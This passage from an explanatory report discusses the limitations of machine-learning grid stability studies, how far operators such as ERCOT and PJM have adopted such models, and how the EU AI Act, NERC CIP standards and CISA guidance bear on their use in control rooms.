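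The method describes generators only by their power output, so it cannot distinguish a machine that is switched off from one that is synchronised but producing nothing, although only the synchronised machine adds inertia. Requiring matched states to have the same generator status as well would solve this problem, but then fewer than 5% of states would have any match.

Failed simulations are another limitation. Engineers tried to simulate 5,136 grid states, and 707 attempts ended with an error. Some failed because of an unexpected line layout, so the archive may lack the unusual conditions that are hardest to match.

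The simulator produced no result for about one state in seven, which also matters for any method that falls back on simulation. Some causes, such as inconsistent file names, are easy to fix. Others, such as a power flow calculation that finds no solution, may be more likely when the grid is under stress. Operators would then need another fallback, such as the conservative limits that engineers prepare offline.

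The simulation results may themselves be slightly optimistic, because each simulation ended no later than four seconds after the fault began and would have missed generators that lost synchronism after several swings. The study covers one grid over seven months, and it replays past data, so no operator used the estimates to make decisions.

### Trials and routine use

A few operators have tried machine-learning security assessment in control rooms. Cremer and Strbac mention tests in Canada and in the European iTesla project that gave promising results but left several problems unsolved. In a later project description, Cremer, Bellizio and colleagues still present machine learning for dynamic security as under investigation.

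ERCOT uses machine learning for other tasks. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes models that forecast the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible consumers up to a week ahead. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find the data errors behind unusual market prices. Mistakes in these tasks can be costly, but a wrong forecast would not directly lead the control room to believe that an unstable grid is safe.

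The paper lists 14 further uses that ERCOT might consider, and transient stability is not among them. Two could help with it indirectly. Machine learning could correct the existing inertia forecasts and use measurements from disturbances to find better parameters for load models. Better parameters would reduce the simulator errors that machine-learning stability models pick up from their training data.

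ERCOT gives several reasons for slow adoption. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, and few of its staff have experience with machine learning. Engineers hesitate to trust models whose reasoning they cannot follow. ERCOT also expects models to need continuous tuning because the grid is changing, sometimes very quickly.

PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, was at a similar stage. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes experiments and names five core needs that PJM must meet to deploy AI successfully and keep it in use. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, completed a technical brochure on machine learning in grid operation in mid-2024. It set up the working group for the brochure because the industry needed to understand how mature and widely used these methods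 were.

Operators do not have to publish which software they use, so some may rely on learned stability models without saying so. The online tools at BC Hydro and other operators described earlier show that fast dynamic security assessment is in practical use. Such assessment does not necessarily use machine learning, so these tools are not evidence that learned models have replaced simulation.

### The EU AI Act

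Annex III of the EU AI Act lists AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity as "high-risk". Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* also names critical infrastructure as a high-risk area. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage their risks, document how they work, allow for human oversight and ensure appropriate accuracy and robustness.

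Whether a stability model counts as a safety component probably depends on its role. A model that automatically disconnects generators after a fault directly protects the grid. It is less clear whether a model that only helps engineers choose which cases to simulate would count.

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The requirements for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

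AI built into products under EU safety legislation has until 2 August 2028 to meet the high-risk requirements, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law also clarifies a grace period for existing systems. As of December 2026, a European operator could therefore introduce a learned stability model without meeting these requirements, though it would still have its ordinary duty to keep the grid secure.

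### North American rules and guidance

In North America, the rules that most directly affect AI in control rooms are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, a set of cybersecurity rules from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid. Most of these standards are older than the current generation of AI, and according to a February 2026 commentary on Energy Central, an industry website, they neither endorse nor forbid it.

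The standards still affect how operators can use AI. ERCOT reports that the standards limit its use of cloud computing, which other industries rely on to train models. Running large numbers of simulations on its own computers would be more expensive. In their 2026 audits, FERC staff also raised the question of what AI tools can access under CIP-004-7, the standard on personnel and access, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber.

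The US cybersecurity agency CISA has published more specific, non-binding advice on AI in industrial control systems. In *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, Wills summarises its four principles, which begin with understanding AI and considering how to use it.

Rules on access and cybersecurity do not limit how many instabilities a model may miss, and they may not require an operator to record that a model has changed. Under CIP-010, utilities keep a baseline of each system's approved configuration and track changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can update a model and change its behaviour without affecting this baseline. The same could happen when engineers retrain a stability model after a line outage. The software would look unchanged, but the model could give different answers for the same operating condition.
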